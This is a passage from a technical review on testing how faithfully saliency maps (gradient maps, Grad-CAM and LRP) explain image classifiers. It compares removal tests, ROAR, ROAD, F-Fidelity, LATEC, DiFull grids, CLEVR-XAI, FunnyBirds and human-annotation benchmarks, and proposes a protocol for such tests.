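Sarpong and Commey include display choices in their ten-item reporting checklist, which they offer as a proposal and not as an agreed standard. They ask authors to state whether they have made the values absolute or normalised, clipped, smoothed, thresholded, aggregated or recoloured them. For the three methods compared here, a caption or appendix should give:

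1. The model, the range of its pixel values and any averaging over crops or noisy copies.
2. The class and the quantity explained, such as a logit or a difference between logits, with its value for this image. If the network predicted another class, name that class too.
3. The layer and grid size for Grad-CAM, or the rule for each group of layers and the treatment of biases for LRP.
4. The method of combining colour channels, and whether negative values were dropped before or after that step.
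5. The number used to scale the map, whether it comes from one image or a set, and any percentile cap.
6. The interpolation method and any threshold used to draw an outline.
7. A colour bar with raw values at both ends and zero marked.
8. The sum of the raw signed map, for methods whose values should add up to the score.
9. The results of the saturation, class and random-weight checks.
10. A link to the raw signed array, so that readers can redraw the map with other settings.

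## Testing faithfulness by removing parts of the input

If a map ranks the parts of an image correctly, removing the highest-ranked parts should lower the class score faster than removing other parts. This test is the most common way to compare attribution methods because it needs no human annotations and measures the network's response directly. But published results for gradient maps, Grad-CAM and LRP conflict, partly because they also depend on how each test removes the parts.

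### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test has four steps:

1. Divide the image into parts, either pixels or larger patches, and rank them by their values in the map.
2. Replace the highest-ranked part with a fill-in, such as black, the average colour or a blurred copy of the same area. Run the network again and record the class score.
3. Replace the next part as well, and continue until nothing of the image remains or the test reaches a fixed number of parts.
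4. Average the results over the steps, then over many images.

Samek and colleagues use the area over the perturbation curve, which is the average drop in the score:

mean drop = 1/(L + 1) × Σ_k [f(x₀) − f(x_k)], for k from 0 to L

Here x₀ is the original image, x_k is the image after k removals, and L is the number of removals.

Suppose an image has a score of 10 and two parts to remove. Removing them in the order ranked by one map takes the score from 10 to 4 to 2. The drops from the original score are 0, 6 and 8, with a mean of 4.67. A second map ranks the parts in the opposite order, so the score goes from 10 to 8 to 2, and the mean drop is 3.33. Both sequences end with the same empty image, so the means differ only because of the order of removal. A random order would give a mean drop of 4.00 on average.

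Many papers report the average score, which would be 5.33 and 6.67 here, instead of the average drop. They call it the deletion AUC (area under the curve), and lower is better. An insertion test starts from the filled-in image and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so a higher average score is better.

Both tests use only the order of a map's values. For class b of the small network, HiResCAM gives (−1, 4) and Grad-CAM gives (1, 2), so both rank position 2 first. Replacing the positions with black in that order takes the score from 3 to −1 to 0. Both maps therefore get the same mean drop of 2.33, although only HiResCAM gives position 1 the correct sign.

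The result can also depend on how ties are broken. The gradient magnitude map for b is (1, 1), so either position can be removed first. Removing one first gives a mean drop of 2.33, and removing the other first gives 0.67. Grad-CAM's final ReLU can create many ties.

### Results for the three methods

Selvaraju and colleagues made reference maps by covering patches of 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 and measuring how much covering each patch changed the class score. The average rank correlation with these maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

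These correlations favour Grad-CAM over guided backpropagation, but they are all low. A correlation of 0.254 accounts for only about 6% of the variance in the ranks. The comparison did not include plain gradient maps or LRP. The reference map is also coarse because it is made by covering patches, and this probably helps Grad-CAM. Covering one patch at a time misses evidence that another patch can replace.

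Four years later, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, ran insertion tests on ResNet50 and VGG16 with photographs from PASCAL VOC and COCO, filling in the missing parts from a blurred copy of each image. Grad-CAM roughly tied for first with RISE, a method that covers the image with many random masks. Integrated gradients and the plain gradient came last.

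The third-placed method, contrastive excitation backpropagation, is closely related to LRP, which Li and colleagues did not test under that name. It divides each unit's relevance in proportion to the positive contributions, as the z⁺-rule does. It then subtracts a second map made with the output unit's weights reversed, as CLRP2 does. It stops at an intermediate layer, so its map is coarser than a full LRP map.

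Kowsar and colleagues ran both tests in 2026 on 11 methods, which again did not include LRP. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten sets of medical images, and kept only the images the network classified correctly. The table shows their results for ResNet-50 on three of these datasets.

| Images | Insertion, gradient | Insertion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, gradient | Deletion, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
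| ImageNet | 0.187 | 0.630 | 0.086 | 0.165 |
| Blood cells | 0.180 | 0.099 | 0.040 | 0.094 |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.855 | 0.474 | 0.915 | 0.411 |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of the 11 methods and the worst deletion score. On blood cells, it was worst on both tests. On breast ultrasound, a dataset with only 156 test images, it was worst on insertion and best on deletion. Reporting only one of these six comparisons could therefore make Grad-CAM look either better or worse than gradients.

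*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, the largest comparison that includes all three methods. For images, LATEC covers 17 methods, three datasets (ImageNet, aerial images and retinal scans) and three networks (ResNet50, EfficientNet-b0 and a transformer). It combines the scores from all networks and datasets, then ranks the methods on each of 11 faithfulness measures. The table shows the ranks on eight of these measures, where 1 is best.

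| Measure | Gradient | Grad-CAM | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 15 | 11 | 14 |
| Deletion | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| Pixel flipping | 9 | 11 | 14 |
| Region perturbation | 14 | 10 | 15 |
| IROF (removes segments of the image) | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| ROAD | 13 | 4 | 16 |
| Infidelity | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Sufficiency | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| Average over all 11 measures | 10.7 | 8.0 | 12.5 |

Grad-CAM has the best average of the three, but it ranks only in the middle of all the methods tested. It came 11th on insertion, whereas it came first in the ImageNet results of Kowsar and colleagues. Its average also worsened to 12.8 on three-dimensional medical scans, where Klein and colleagues found its maps coarser and less focused.

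LRP ranked 11th or lower on every measure except sufficiency, which in this benchmark checks whether images with similar maps receive the same prediction. Klein and colleagues think LRP did badly because it assigned relevance to very few pixels and left out others that mattered. They note that the result contradicts some earlier studies that found LRP highly faithful, but agrees with another.

LRP's low ranks apply to the versions tested. The benchmark used the ε- and γ-rules on the convolutional networks and a different rule on the transformer, and Klein and colleagues acknowledge that these changes bias the relevance values. Gradient × input, which equals basic LRP in a ReLU network such as ResNet50, had an average rank of 7.1 in the benchmark, better than Grad-CAM. The choice of rule could therefore explain much of LRP's poor result, at least on ResNet50.

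Ranks also don't show how far apart the methods are, so the one in 15th place may be almost as good as the one in 5th, or far worse. Klein and colleagues say that they compare methods with each other and do not assess how faithful any one of them is.

### Why the results conflict

One reason is that removal creates images unlike any in the training data. When parts of a photograph are blacked out, the score may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because evidence is missing. Li and colleagues show an insertion sequence for an aeroplane in which the probability stays close to zero and then jumps to nearly one after the test restores a few more pixels. The area under such a curve depends mostly on when the jump happens, and the jump may be a poor measure of the importance of the pixels restored just before it.

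The fill-in also changes what the test measures. In the small network, replacing position 2 with black lowers the score for b by 4, from 3 to −1. Replacing it with the image's average colour (red 1.5, green 2) lowers the score by only 0.5, to 2.5. Replacing position 1 raises the score by 1 with either fill-in. Position 2 has four times the effect of position 1 if we use black, but half the effect if we use the average colour. Both results are correct because they compare the image with different alternatives.

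A fill-in can also hide a map's errors if it uses the same reference value as the map. If the network encodes black as 0, gradient × input assigns zero relevance to every black pixel. Replacing those pixels with black changes nothing, so a black fill-in never shows that the map missed a black object. A blurred fill-in avoids the sharp edges of black patches but keeps the broad colours, so if a network recognises an orange by its colour, blurring the orange may hardly lower the class score.

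The third reason is that tests using a coarse map remove or restore pixels in connected blocks. Each cell of ResNet-50's last feature maps covers 32 by 32 pixels, or about 2% of the image. The first 2% restored in an insertion test with Grad-CAM is therefore a solid block, perhaps showing a dog's eye and muzzle, whereas a gradient map restores about 1,000 pixels that may be scattered across the image, from which the network can recognise little.

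Deletion favors scattered maps over solid blocks, the reverse of insertion. Scattered black pixels disturb texture and edges everywhere, so the score falls quickly even if the pixels are not especially important. Removing a solid block leaves the rest of the object intact. This fits the ImageNet results of Kowsar and colleagues, where Grad-CAM was best on insertion and worst on deletion. As a lower bound, they included a version of integrated gradients that follows random directions. Its deletion score was 0.082, where lower is better, compared with 0.086 for the gradient and 0.165 for Grad-CAM. The deletion test is therefore probably measuring scatter more than faithfulness here.

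The LATEC ranks show a similar pattern. On deletion, Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Grad-CAM++ ranked 12th, 13th and 14th. On IROF, which removes whole segments of the image, they took the first three places. However, block size does not fully explain the results. In the ultrasound images, deleting pixels in the gradient's order left the average probability at 0.915, so removing scattered pixels hardly changed that network's output.

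### ROAR, ROAD and F-Fidelity

ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) trains a new network on altered images, so that the network isn't tested on images unlike those it was trained on. It removes from each training image the parts that an attribution method ranks highest, retrains, and measures how much accuracy falls. A large fall is supposed to mean that the method found the important parts.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) describes two weaknesses of ROAR. First, the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. If ROAR removes a cat-shaped area from every picture of a cat, the new network can learn to recognise the hole. Its accuracy then stays high, so an accurate map scores badly. Second, ROAR requires training a new network for every method it compares, which takes a lot of time and computation.

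Retraining can also mislead anyone who wants to explain a particular network. Suppose the original network recognises dogs only by their ears. A new network trained on images with the ears removed may learn to use the nose and reach the same accuracy. The ears would then wrongly appear unimportant to the original network.

ROAD (Remove and Debias) keeps the original network and changes the fill-in. It replaces each missing pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours, which makes the outline of the removed area harder to see. This works best for scattered pixels. In the middle of a large block, the neighbours are missing too, so the fill-in becomes a smooth patch that may still differ from the images the network was trained on. In LATEC, switching from deletion to ROAD moved the gradient from 9th to 13th and Grad-CAM from 12th to 4th.

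F-Fidelity takes a middle course between retraining and leaving the network alone:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the network on images with randomly chosen parts missing, up to a fraction β of the image. The masks do not depend on any attribution method, so one copy serves for all of them.
2. Take the highest-ranked parts of a map and remove a random selection of them, never more than the fraction β of the whole image. Measure how much accuracy falls.
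3. Do the same with the lowest-ranked parts. Removing them should do little harm.

For example, if β is 10% and the map highlights about 10,000 pixels, or 20% of a 224-by-224 image, the test can remove at most about 5,000 of them, half of the highlighted area. Repeating the random selection shows the average effect.

Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity on existing attribution methods that they had made progressively worse with random changes, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier measures on images, text and time series. Ordinary removal sometimes scored completely random maps above maps that matched the known answer.

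This is good evidence that F-Fidelity can detect noise in a map, but weaker evidence that it can rank different methods, because Grad-CAM and a gradient map differ in resolution and meaning as well as noise. The test also measures the fine-tuned copy, which may rely on different parts of the input from the original model.

Limiting the number of missing pixels may not solve the problem for coarse maps either. If fine-tuning removes 10% of the pixels at random, a block of 16 by 16 pixels loses about 26 of its 256. In the example above, the test removes about 128 from every such block in the highlighted area. The total number of missing pixels is within the range used in fine-tuning, but they are more concentrated. Fine-tuning with missing patches as well as single pixels should reduce this mismatch.

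### When accepted measures rank maps differently

Solving the problem of unfamiliar images would not make all the measures agree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two measures "rank-non-equivalent" if there is a case in which one prefers the first of two explanations and the other prefers the second. They prove this for every pair among three established measures:

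- Sufficiency is the drop in the score when only the highlighted part remains. Lower is better. (LATEC uses the same name for a different measure.)
- Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score when only the highlighted part is missing. Higher is better.
- Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in the score that a map predicts and the change that occurs. Lower is better.

The first two can conflict. Suppose the ears add 4 points to a "dog" score. If the ears are missing, the nose adds 3 points instead. The coat always adds 3 points, so the whole image scores 7. One map ranks the ears highest and another ranks the coat highest.

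| Highlighted part | Score with only this part | Sufficiency | Score without this part | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 4 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Coat | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The first map is better on sufficiency and the second is better on comprehensiveness. Both results are valid because the ears are the best single piece of evidence, but the network can compensate for losing them more easily than for losing the coat. Insertion and deletion repeat these two tests for highlighted areas of every size, so their results can conflict for the same reason.

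Infidelity tests the values in a map as well as their order. It multiplies each value by the change in the corresponding input to predict the change in the score, so the map should be in the units of a gradient. For class b of the small network, lowering green at position 2 by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1. The gradient there is 1, which predicts this drop exactly, while basic LRP gives green a value of 3, which would predict a drop of 0.3. But if we set green to zero, the score falls by 3, which matches the LRP value. Gradients therefore do better when infidelity uses small random changes, while LRP can do better in a version that removes whole inputs.

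Scaling maps for display can make infidelity hard to interpret. Kowsar and colleagues scaled every map to the range from 0 to 1 before computing infidelity, which discards the sign and units that infidelity is meant to test. Their ImageNet values, 0.087 for the gradient and 0.081 for Grad-CAM, are therefore weak evidence of whether either map predicts the size of a change in the model's output.

In LATEC, Klein and colleagues tested whether the faithfulness measures agreed on a method's rank significantly more than random ranks would, for each network and dataset. The measures met this standard in 67% of cases for the gradient, 56% for Grad-CAM and 22% for LRP. An average rank for LRP therefore often combines ranks that agree little with each other.

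Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a shared requirement, but that someone designing a test still has to decide which altered inputs to compare with the original, what result would support the map, and how to combine the results. They argue that the use of the explanation should justify these choices. For instance, someone who wants to know whether a tumour alone is enough for a diagnosis needs an insertion test. A deletion test suits someone who wants to know whether the network needs a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray.

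A good score is also weaker evidence of faithfulness if the method was designed to achieve it. In 2026 work on search-based attribution, Gu and colleagues divide an image into 64 regions and look for the combinations that give the highest class score on their own, which is what an insertion test measures. On one set of ImageNet photographs, a greedy search with ResNet-101 reached an insertion score of 0.841 and a deletion score of 0.130. Their improved search raised insertion to 0.848 but worsened deletion to 0.142. Each search took nearly 4,000 forward passes per image. Such a search is useful for estimating the best achievable score, but its high score is not independent evidence of faithfulness.

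### A protocol for removal tests

The following steps make a comparison of gradient maps, Grad-CAM and LRP harder to misread:

1. **Measure what the map explains.** If the map starts from the difference between two logits, record that difference at every step. Include misclassified images if users will want explanations of errors, since tests on correct predictions say nothing about them.
2. **Use equal resolution.** Add up each map's raw signed values within the same grid, such as 7 by 7 cells for ResNet-50, and remove whole cells. For a gradient map, use magnitudes, because signed derivatives can cancel within a cell. This tests whether the maps find the right regions. Test pixel detail separately, and only between maps that have it.
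3. **Add a random ranking.** Remove the same cells in at least ten random orders and average the results. Also try removing cells from the centre outwards, because photographers usually put the main object in the middle. A map that does no better than these controls has not shown that it reflects the network.
4. **Use several fill-ins.** Try the average colour, a blurred copy and an interpolation from neighbouring pixels, and report each result separately. If the order of the methods changes with the fill-in, the test does not support a general ranking.
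5. **Run both deletion and insertion.** Report the score of the original image and of the completely filled-in image. If the two are close, the test has little room to separate good maps from bad ones.
6. **State how the test handles signs and ties.** Rank Grad-CAM cells before the final ReLU, or break ties at random and average over several runs.
7. **Give uncertainty intervals for the differences.** Compute the difference between two methods for each image, then resample the images many times to get a 95% interval for the average. Separate averages can hide whether a gap is real. The two infidelity values above differ by 0.006, and the spreads reported with them are 0.17 and 0.18. If these are standard deviations over about 4,000 images, each average has a standard error of about 0.003, so the gap could easily be chance.

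Deletion and insertion together take about 3,800 forward passes per image with 49 cells, three maps, ten random orders and three fill-ins. If that is too many, testing fewer images is better than dropping the controls, because the intervals will show how much precision the smaller sample loses.

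## Testing faithfulness where the right answer is known

A removal test changes the image, so the network may react to the change itself as well as to the missing evidence. Researchers can avoid this by using cases in which they already know where the evidence is and measuring how much of a map's attribution falls there. They can cut connections inside the network, generate images in which only certain objects matter, or rely on outlines drawn by people. Cutting connections gives the most certain answer and human outlines the least certain.

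### Grids of four photographs

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, arranged ImageNet photographs in 2-by-2 grids and computed a map for the class of one photograph at a time. They used only photographs that the network had classified with a confidence of at least 0.99. A map's score is the share of its positive attribution that falls on the right photograph:

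localisation score = positive attribution in the target photograph / positive attribution in the whole grid

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. The study covers seven convolutional networks, with VGG19 and ResNet152 as the main examples, and 2,000 maps per method in each setting.

In the ordinary grid test, the four photographs show different classes and the network processes the grid as one image, so every photograph can influence every class score. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, the fur of one may raise the score of the other, and a map that highlights both dogs loses points even though it may be correct. Rao and colleagues found that many of the worst-scoring maps highlighted features that fitted the target class but were in another photograph, and the network may have used those features.

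Their second setting, DiFull, removes this doubt. The convolutional layers process each photograph separately, and each photograph has its own copy of the classification layers. A class score depends on only one photograph, so any attribution on the other three is an error. Rao and colleagues also put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners. A method that highlights a class wherever it appears, even where the network did not use it, will mark both.

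Grad-CAM marked both, because it applies one averaged weight per channel to the whole grid. Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM had the same fault. Gradient maps, gradient × input, integrated gradients and LayerCAM assigned almost no attribution to the disconnected photographs. The result agrees with the experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, in which Grad-CAM highlighted a strip of the image that could not affect the network's output.

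LRP also passed, but only on the original network. When Rao and colleagues inserted a layer with two extra units that cancelled each other, the z⁺-rule moved almost all the relevance to the disconnected photographs, even though the network's output stayed the same.

Gradient-based methods pass DiFull by construction, because the output's derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. DiFull also does not test whether the attribution inside the target photograph is correct. Rao and colleagues therefore treat passing as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

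### Comparing methods at the same depth

Grad-CAM did well on the ordinary grids at the last convolutional layer, where it is usually applied. Gradient maps, gradient × input and integrated gradients did badly at the input pixels, where positive values were nearly as common outside the target photograph as inside it. But Grad-CAM traces the score back through only the few layers above the one it uses, while the pixel methods trace it through the entire network. Rao and colleagues therefore ran every method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer.

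| Method | Ordinary grid, at the input | Ordinary grid, at the last convolutional layer | Second image of the class, disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Poor | Poor | Not marked |
| Gradient × input | Poor | Good | Not marked |
| Grad-CAM | Poor | Good | Marked |
| LRP with the z⁺-rule in the convolutional layers | Good | Good | Not marked |

At the last convolutional layer, gradient × input did about as well as Grad-CAM. Gradient × input at this layer is HiResCAM, which in ResNet152 equals Grad-CAM apart from scale, so the two had to match there. The match is informative only in VGG19, where the two methods can differ.

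The plain gradient still scored lower because, with global average pooling, its map at that layer is uniform and scores 0.25 on any grid. All the information about location comes from multiplying by the activations.

Grad-CAM got much worse when Rao and colleagues applied it to layers closer to the input. On VGG19, its median score at the input was below that of a uniform map. Its advantage in many published comparisons therefore comes at least partly from the layer it uses. Gradient × input at the last convolutional layer does as well as Grad-CAM on ordinary grids and does not mark disconnected images, so someone who needs only a coarse region can use it instead.

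### Blurring a pixel map

Rao and colleagues also blurred the finished pixel maps with a Gaussian filter. With a filter 257 pixels wide on a grid of 448 by 448 pixels, integrated gradients at the input of VGG19 scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. Gradient × input also improved greatly.

An example shows how blurring can have such a large effect. Suppose the target photograph adds 8 to the class score and another photograph subtracts 2. In the pixel map, the target might have positive values that sum to 50 and negative values that sum to −42, while the other photograph has sums of 40 and −42. The localisation score counts only positive values, so it is 50/(50 + 40) = 0.56. If we first add up all the values within each photograph, we get 8 and −2, and the score is 1. The original map had the correct totals, but the score left out the negative values needed to calculate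 them. A Gaussian filter has a similar effect because it adds up values over a neighbourhood instead of a whole photograph.

This works for gradient × input because its values sum to the class score in a ReLU network, apart from the biases. It did not work in the ResNets or in a version of VGG19 with batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation centres the activations around zero, which makes the signs of the contributions almost random and moves much of the information into the biases, which gradient × input leaves out. Integrated gradients improved in both kinds of network.

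| Blurred method at the input | Network | Rank correlation with Grad-CAM before blurring | After blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Gradient × input | VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Gradient × input | ResNet152 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The correlations compare the localisation scores of Grad-CAM maps with those of maps blurred by a filter 129 pixels wide, across the ordinary grids. A high value means that the two maps succeeded and failed on the same photographs.

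Unlike SmoothGrad, blurring takes no extra passes through the network. In a comparison on VGG11 and ResNet18, blurring also localised better than SmoothGrad with 15 copies, except for gradient × input on ResNet18. But it loses the fine detail that people choose a pixel map for. The 129-pixel filter has a standard deviation of about 32 pixels, the width of one cell in a ResNet's last feature maps. Blurring also spreads some attribution across the borders between photographs, which slightly lowered the DiFull scores.

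### Why LRP's score depends on γ

LRP was the only method that located the target photograph well at all three depths. This version used the ε-rule in the fully connected layers, the z⁺-rule in the convolutional layers and the zᴮ-rule at the input. Rao and colleagues then replaced the z⁺-rule with the γ-rule and varied γ. The maps located the photograph poorly when γ was 0.01 or less, especially at the input, but well when γ was 0.1 or 0.25, as with the z⁺-rule.

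Rao and colleagues doubt that the high score shows faithfulness. A rule that considers only positive contributions preserves the sign of the relevance as it passes back through the layers. In the example above, the 8 would reach the pixels entirely as positive values and the −2 entirely as negative ones, so the localisation score would be 1. Any rule that preserved the sign and kept the relevance within its photograph would get the same score, even if it divided the relevance among the pixels at random.

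The score at the input therefore largely repeats the score at the last convolutional layer, where the ε-rule had already located the right photograph. The map omits the negative contributions in the layers between, although they are part of the network's computation. This fits Sixt and colleagues' finding that the fine detail of a z⁺-map hardly depends on the class.

Newer results suggest that a larger γ improves pixel-flipping scores as well as localisation. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a localisation score of 0.711 for a composite with the γ-rule, 0.603 for the ε-rule and 0.481 for the gradient. On pixel flipping, where lower is better, the composite scored 4.43, the ε-rule 4.91 and the gradient 5.91, with settings chosen for faithfulness. This weakens the suspicion that γ only exploits the way a grid test counts positive values, although preserving the sign of whole regions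 may also help in pixel flipping, which uses the order of the pixels.

### Questions about coloured shapes

Researchers can also generate images in which the network has to use a particular object. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses rendered scenes of 3 to 10 simple shapes on a grey surface. A network receives a scene and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The benchmark has 10,000 scenes, 39,761 questions about a single object and 100,000 more complex questions.

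The network answered 98.2% of the single-object questions correctly, and Arras and colleagues computed maps only for correct answers. They scored the maps with two measures. Mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that lies on the target object. For rank accuracy, they selected the highest-ranked pixels, equal in number to the pixels in the object, and calculated the fraction that lay on the object.

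| Method | Mass accuracy | Mass accuracy, large objects | Rank accuracy | Rank accuracy, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

LRP scores by far the highest and Grad-CAM by far the lowest. The complex questions gave a similar result, with mass accuracies of 0.82 for LRP, 0.45 for the gradient and 0.15 for Grad-CAM. Several features of the benchmark exaggerate the difference.

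Because of Grad-CAM's low resolution, one cell of its map can be larger than a small object. Much of that cell's attribution then falls outside the object, even when the cell is the right one. For objects of more than 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy equals the gradient's.

How the colour channels are combined also matters. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways and kept the best for each method. For mass accuracy, the best ways squared the values, which concentrates a map on its strongest pixels. If an object's pixels have a value of 3 and an equal number of other pixels have a value of 1, the object holds 75% of the total before squaring and 90% after it. A Grad-CAM map has only one channel, so the comparison used its unsquared values.

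The network's structure puts Grad-CAM at a further disadvantage. The question enters the network only after the convolutional layers, so the feature maps are the same for every question about a scene. Later layers select the relevant object, and the derivatives at each position reflect that selection. Grad-CAM averages those derivatives over all positions and loses most of this information. An ordinary ResNet classifier has no such selection step after its last feature maps, so Grad-CAM's mass accuracy of 0.09 on this network does not indicate how well it would do on a ResNet.

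LRP's score is also the best of several, because Arras and colleagues chose the version of each method that did best on the single-object questions and reported its score on those same questions. For LRP, this version used the αβ-rule with α = 1 in all hidden layers and the zᴮ-rule at the input. Using the ε-rule throughout did very poorly. Integrated gradients reached a mass accuracy of 0.71 with the average colour as its baseline, but only 0.27 with black. Someone explaining a new network can't choose settings this way because they don't know the correct explanation in advance.

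Arras and colleagues take the result as evidence against earlier warnings that guided backpropagation fails the random-weight check and that maps from positive-only rules converge. But changing the question changes the activations in the later layers, and therefore how the rule divides relevance, whereas changing the target class in an ordinary classifier leaves the activations unchanged. The benchmark used only the answer the network gave, so it did not test whether the maps for two possible answers to the same question would differ. A rule can therefore do well on this benchmark and still give nearly identical maps for "zebra" and "elephant".

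The benchmark assumes that a network that answers correctly must have used the target object. This is most plausible for questions about colour, because only the object shows its own colour. For questions about shape, the network could also use the object's shadow, which the masks leave out. On the colour questions alone, the mass accuracies were almost unchanged, at 0.87 for LRP, 0.49 for the gradient and 0.09 for Grad-CAM.

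### Birds with removable parts

A mask of the target object does not show which parts of it the network relied on. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) found this out by removing parts. They rendered 50 invented species of cartoon birds, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Because the birds are computer models, the researchers could render the same scene again without the beak, leaving no black patch. They also included birds with missing parts in the training images, so the altered test images resembled images the network had trained on.

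The benchmark has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, and combines three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Completeness** measures whether the parts that a map marks as important are enough for the network's prediction, whether the prediction changes without them, and whether the map avoids irrelevant parts.
- **Correctness** compares the summed attribution of each part with the drop in the class score when that part alone is missing. It converts their rank correlation r to (1 + r)/2, so 0.5 means no relationship.
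- **Contrastivity** uses two other species, each of which shares two different parts with the bird in the picture. The map for each species should give more attribution to the parts that this species shares.

| Network and method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, gradient × input | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| VGG16, Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
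| VGG16, integrated gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, gradient × input | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50, integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Grad-CAM came last on the coloured shapes but did better than gradient × input on both networks here. On VGG16 it had the highest mean of the methods that work with any of the networks. Hesse and colleagues did not test the plain gradient, and they tested LRP only in a version for transformers. That version had a mean of 0.86, compared with 0.66 for Grad-CAM on the same transformer.

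The correctness scores on ResNet-50 are low for all three methods in the table. Grad-CAM's score of 0.55 corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.10, so its maps gave almost no information about which of the five parts mattered most. Averaging the derivatives cannot be the cause, because it does no harm at the last layer of a standard ResNet. Hesse and colleagues suggest that coarse maps score poorly because the parts are small, and that one number per part may be too simple to describe what a network does.

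The correctness score assumes that each part has its own separate effect, which is wrong if one part can substitute for another. This is possible because the species differ in several parts. The benchmark's "right answer" is therefore the measured effect of one particular intervention, although that intervention is cleaner than blacking out pixels.

### When the network does not follow the design

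The designers of any synthetic benchmark know which features determine the label, but a trained network may have found another way to predict it. *XAI-Units* (2025) points out that an answer key derived from the data may not match an imperfectly trained model, and argues that such keys are trustworthy only for handcrafted models, whose computation the designer has fixed. Hao's small hand-built LSTM networks meet this condition.

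*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) instead places circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books to make shortcuts unlikely. Each shape's colour, size, angle and position vary at random. The background gives no clue to the class, so the shape is the only reliable evidence. A network could still recognise a triangle by one corner. A map covering only that corner would then be faithful but would not match the full mask.

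High accuracy makes a benchmark's assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it. A direct check is to change everything except the supposed evidence and see whether the score stays the same. Hesse and colleagues tested the background objects in their scenes this way. Removing one lowered the class score by less than 5% in at least 99% of cases on the networks in the table, so a map that highlights those objects is very probably wrong.

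### Agreement with human annotation

For photographs and medical scans, the reference answer is usually an outline drawn by a person. In the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest bright region of each map and compared it with the hand-drawn box around the object. With VGG-16 on ImageNet, the localisation error was 56.51% for Grad-CAM and 61.12% for gradient maps. A box counts as an error if it overlaps too little with the hand-drawn one or if the network predicts the wrong class. No attribution method can prevent the second kind of error.

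Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation*, compared seven methods, including Grad-CAM and LRP, with radiologists' outlines of abnormalities. Grad-CAM generally located the abnormalities best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than a separate group of radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes, as one would expect given Grad-CAM's coarse grid.

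These results are useful to a hospital that wants to show clinicians where an abnormality is, but they are a poor measure of faithfulness. A faithful map fails the test whenever the network relied on something outside the outline, such as the drain that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. It can also fail when the network used the right object. If the network recognises a dog by its head, and the head fills 20% of the box around the dog, a map that covers exactly the head overlaps with the box by 20% and fails a test that requires 50%.

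Researchers can test whether the network used the outlined area by covering it and measuring the score, as Kohlbrenner and colleagues did. If the score hardly changes, the outline is a poor guide to what the network used. If the score falls sharply, the network needed something inside the outline, and a map that puts most of its attribution elsewhere is harder to defend. Even then, the outline does not show which part of the object mattered.

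High overlap can also result from where the target sits in the image. Arras and colleagues note that simply pointing to the centre does well on some localisation tests. This baseline would do much worse on the grids and scattered shapes, where the target can be anywhere.

### Whether a map helps people to predict the model

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, tested how well people could use saliency maps. They recruited 166 graduates in information and communication technology and showed each of them maps from only one method: Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME, which alters parts of an image and measures how the prediction changes. Participants used the maps to estimate a classifier's accuracy and judge which images it would classify correctly. They also rated their trust and satisfaction. The researchers separately scored the methods on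 mathematical measures of faithfulness, robustness, complexity and localisation.

The three evaluation approaches gave different results. Participants did best with Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation scored best on the mathematical measures, and trust and satisfaction did not differ between the methods. Some mathematical measures were associated with how well participants understood the classifier, but often in a counterintuitive way.

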